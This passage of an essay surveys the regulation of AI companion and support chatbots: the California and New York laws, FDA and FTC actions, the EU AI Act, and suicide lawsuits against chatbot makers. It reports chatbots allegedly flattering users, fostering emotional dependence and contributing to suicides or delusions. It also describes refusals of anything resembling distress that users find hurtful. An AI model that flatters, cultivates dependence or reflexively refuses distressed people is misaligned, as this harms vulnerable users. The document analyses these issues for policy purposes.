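The law requires little for adult users. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a published protocol for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service. Dana knows that her assistant is a program, so unless she is suicidal, the law does very little for her. It doesn't address whether an assistant should encourage someone to resign after hearing only their side.

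California added stronger rules for children in September 2026. Adam's Law takes its name from Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with a user under 18:

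- trying to diagnose or treat them, unless it is a regulated medical device
- claiming to understand them because of a special relationship
- encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support
- praising or flattering them excessively
- discouraging them from taking breaks or from taking concerns to a suitable adult

By default, children will be able to use the chatbot for up to an hour per session and two hours a day, and it will not use earlier conversations in new ones. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Independent auditors will begin checking larger companies' compliance by 2029.

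These rules address several of the ways a chatbot might gain influence, including memory, constant availability and flattery. An operator that does not determine users' ages must apply most of the protections to everyone, so some adults may get them too. The timing also appears to leave a gap. The new law deletes the 2025 law's duties towards known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. It sets no later date for that deletion, which would therefore normally take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the new duties begin.

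New York's law, in force since November 2025, is narrower than California's. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (AGORA, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Operators must detect and respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must remind users that they are not talking to a human.

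By mid-2026, a dozen states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All the laws require a crisis protocol and some form of AI disclosure, and most exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship. The table compares the laws of the five states discussed here.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main penalty or remedy | Does it reach a general-purpose assistant used for support? |
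|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy, including licensed therapists | Up to $10,000 per violation | Probably not, unless someone offers it as therapy |
| Nevada | AI providers, therapists and public schools | Up to $15,000 per violation | Mainly if the provider suggests it can give professional care |
| Utah | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Up to $2,500 per violation | Possibly, if a reasonable person would expect it to help with a mental health condition |
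| California (2025 and 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Lawsuits by injured users; up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation of Adam's Law | Probably |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | Up to $15,000 a day | Probably not, if designed and marketed mainly for efficiency or research |

### Federal agencies and the European Union

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. In November 2025, the FDA's digital health advisers met to discuss generative AI for mental health, including what evidence and monitoring a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression would need. At that time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. A general-purpose assistant can stay outside these rules as long as its developer makes no medical claims,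 even if many depressed people use it.

This puts companies that build chatbots specifically for therapy at a disadvantage. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation, at a time when anyone could confide in ChatGPT.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of any kind, so its powers extend to general-purpose assistants. In September 2025, it asked seven companies how they assessed the safety of chatbots acting as companions and how they limited the chatbots' effects on children. The recipients, listed in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025), included OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. The agency made these requests for a study, not to enforce the law against a particular company.

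The investigation the FTC confirmed in September 2026 is more serious. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI that October. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law, and its reported requests do not focus on emotional support. It could still act if, for example, a company had misled users about the privacy of their conversations.

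The European Union's AI Act applies to any AI system on the EU market. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

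In principle, this covers a general-purpose assistant, but ordinary sycophancy would be hard to prosecute. The ban on manipulation applies only if the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. If Dana was already inclined to resign, a regulator would struggle to show that the assistant's agreement changed her decision. Researchers have the same difficulty in measuring deference.

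### Lawsuits over harm

Most of the best-known lawsuits concern deaths. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this defense at that stage and allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused Sewell's death.

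Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their son, Adam. They claim that the company designed GPT-4o to encourage emotional dependence and that it practised psychology without a licence. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. A press release from the California State Senate states that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", but the two sides dispute the chatbot's part in his death.

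Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides. In the other three, users said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a breakdown.

Many of these claims rest on product liability, the law that applies to a car with faulty brakes. A plaintiff can win by showing that the design was unreasonably dangerous, without showing that the chatbot was a therapist or had an alliance with the user. Transcripts give courts a fuller record than they usually have of therapy. But courts still have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, since a vulnerable person may already have been in danger.

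Someone like Dana would have a weaker case. If she resigned on the assistant's advice and regretted it, she would have lost income but suffered no physical injury, which makes a product liability claim much harder. Malpractice law would help her only if a court accepted that the developer owed her a professional's duty of care.

### Which duties should apply

One proposal is to hold assistants to the duties of therapists. People tell assistants the same secrets they tell therapists and may be just as vulnerable, so it seems arbitrary to require only therapists to keep them. Confidentiality is probably the easiest duty to transfer, because a company can limit who sees a conversation and legislators can extend therapist-patient privilege to cover it. The privilege could belong to the user, as it belongs to the patient in therapy, so that users could still produce their own chats if they sued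 the company.

Other duties would work poorly if applied to AI companies. A therapist's duty of care depends on knowing the client's circumstances and being able to follow up next week. A company that owed this duty to hundreds of millions of people might protect itself by having its assistant refuse anything that sounded like distress, and some users already find such refusals hurtful.

Illinois and Nevada have instead forbidden AI to take the role of therapist. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes Illinois's licensing secretary, Mario Treto, as saying that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals". In NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's association of social workers objects to platforms that claim to offer therapy "without credentials, oversight, or accountability". Although the association represents people who compete with such products,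 its objection has some force, because a platform that falsely claims to be a therapist invites trust it hasn't earned.

A ban most hurts people who can't get a therapist. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could deny its residents a safe and effective treatment. There isn't yet enough evidence to call these products safe and effective in general, but Therabot helped people more than being on a waiting list did. For someone who can't afford a therapist, that may be a more realistic comparison than seeing one.

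These bans may also push people towards less suitable chatbots. The bans fall hardest on companies that openly build a product for therapy and test it, but leave ChatGPT available as long as nobody calls it a therapist. A law against therapy chatbots would have changed little for the people in the Belgian survey, most of whom already used ChatGPT.

The remaining option is to create new legal duties for a product that many people confide in. Adam's Law does this for children. The year before, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have allowed companion chatbots for children only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom thought the bill might amount to a ban on children's use, according to DLA Piper (2025).

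Such duties can apply to whatever people use, whether or not a chatbot can be party to an alliance. But they can be vague or have unwanted effects. Companies and courts will disagree about when praise becomes "disproportionate to the context". A one-hour limit might cut off a frightened teenager at midnight, and switching off memory could leave the chatbot with no record that the same teenager had been in danger the night before. A rule against encouraging emotional reliance is harder to justify for adults, who may reasonably prefer an assistant to nothing.

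For adults, new duties look more promising than a ban or the full set of therapists' duties. Legislators could protect the privacy of personal conversations, forbid false claims to be a professional, and require large developers to test whether people who rely on their assistants for support end up better or worse off. Dana could still ask an assistant whether to resign. But these laws wouldn't give her someone who knows her and will ask next week how things turned out, so the case for affordable therapy remains just as strong.
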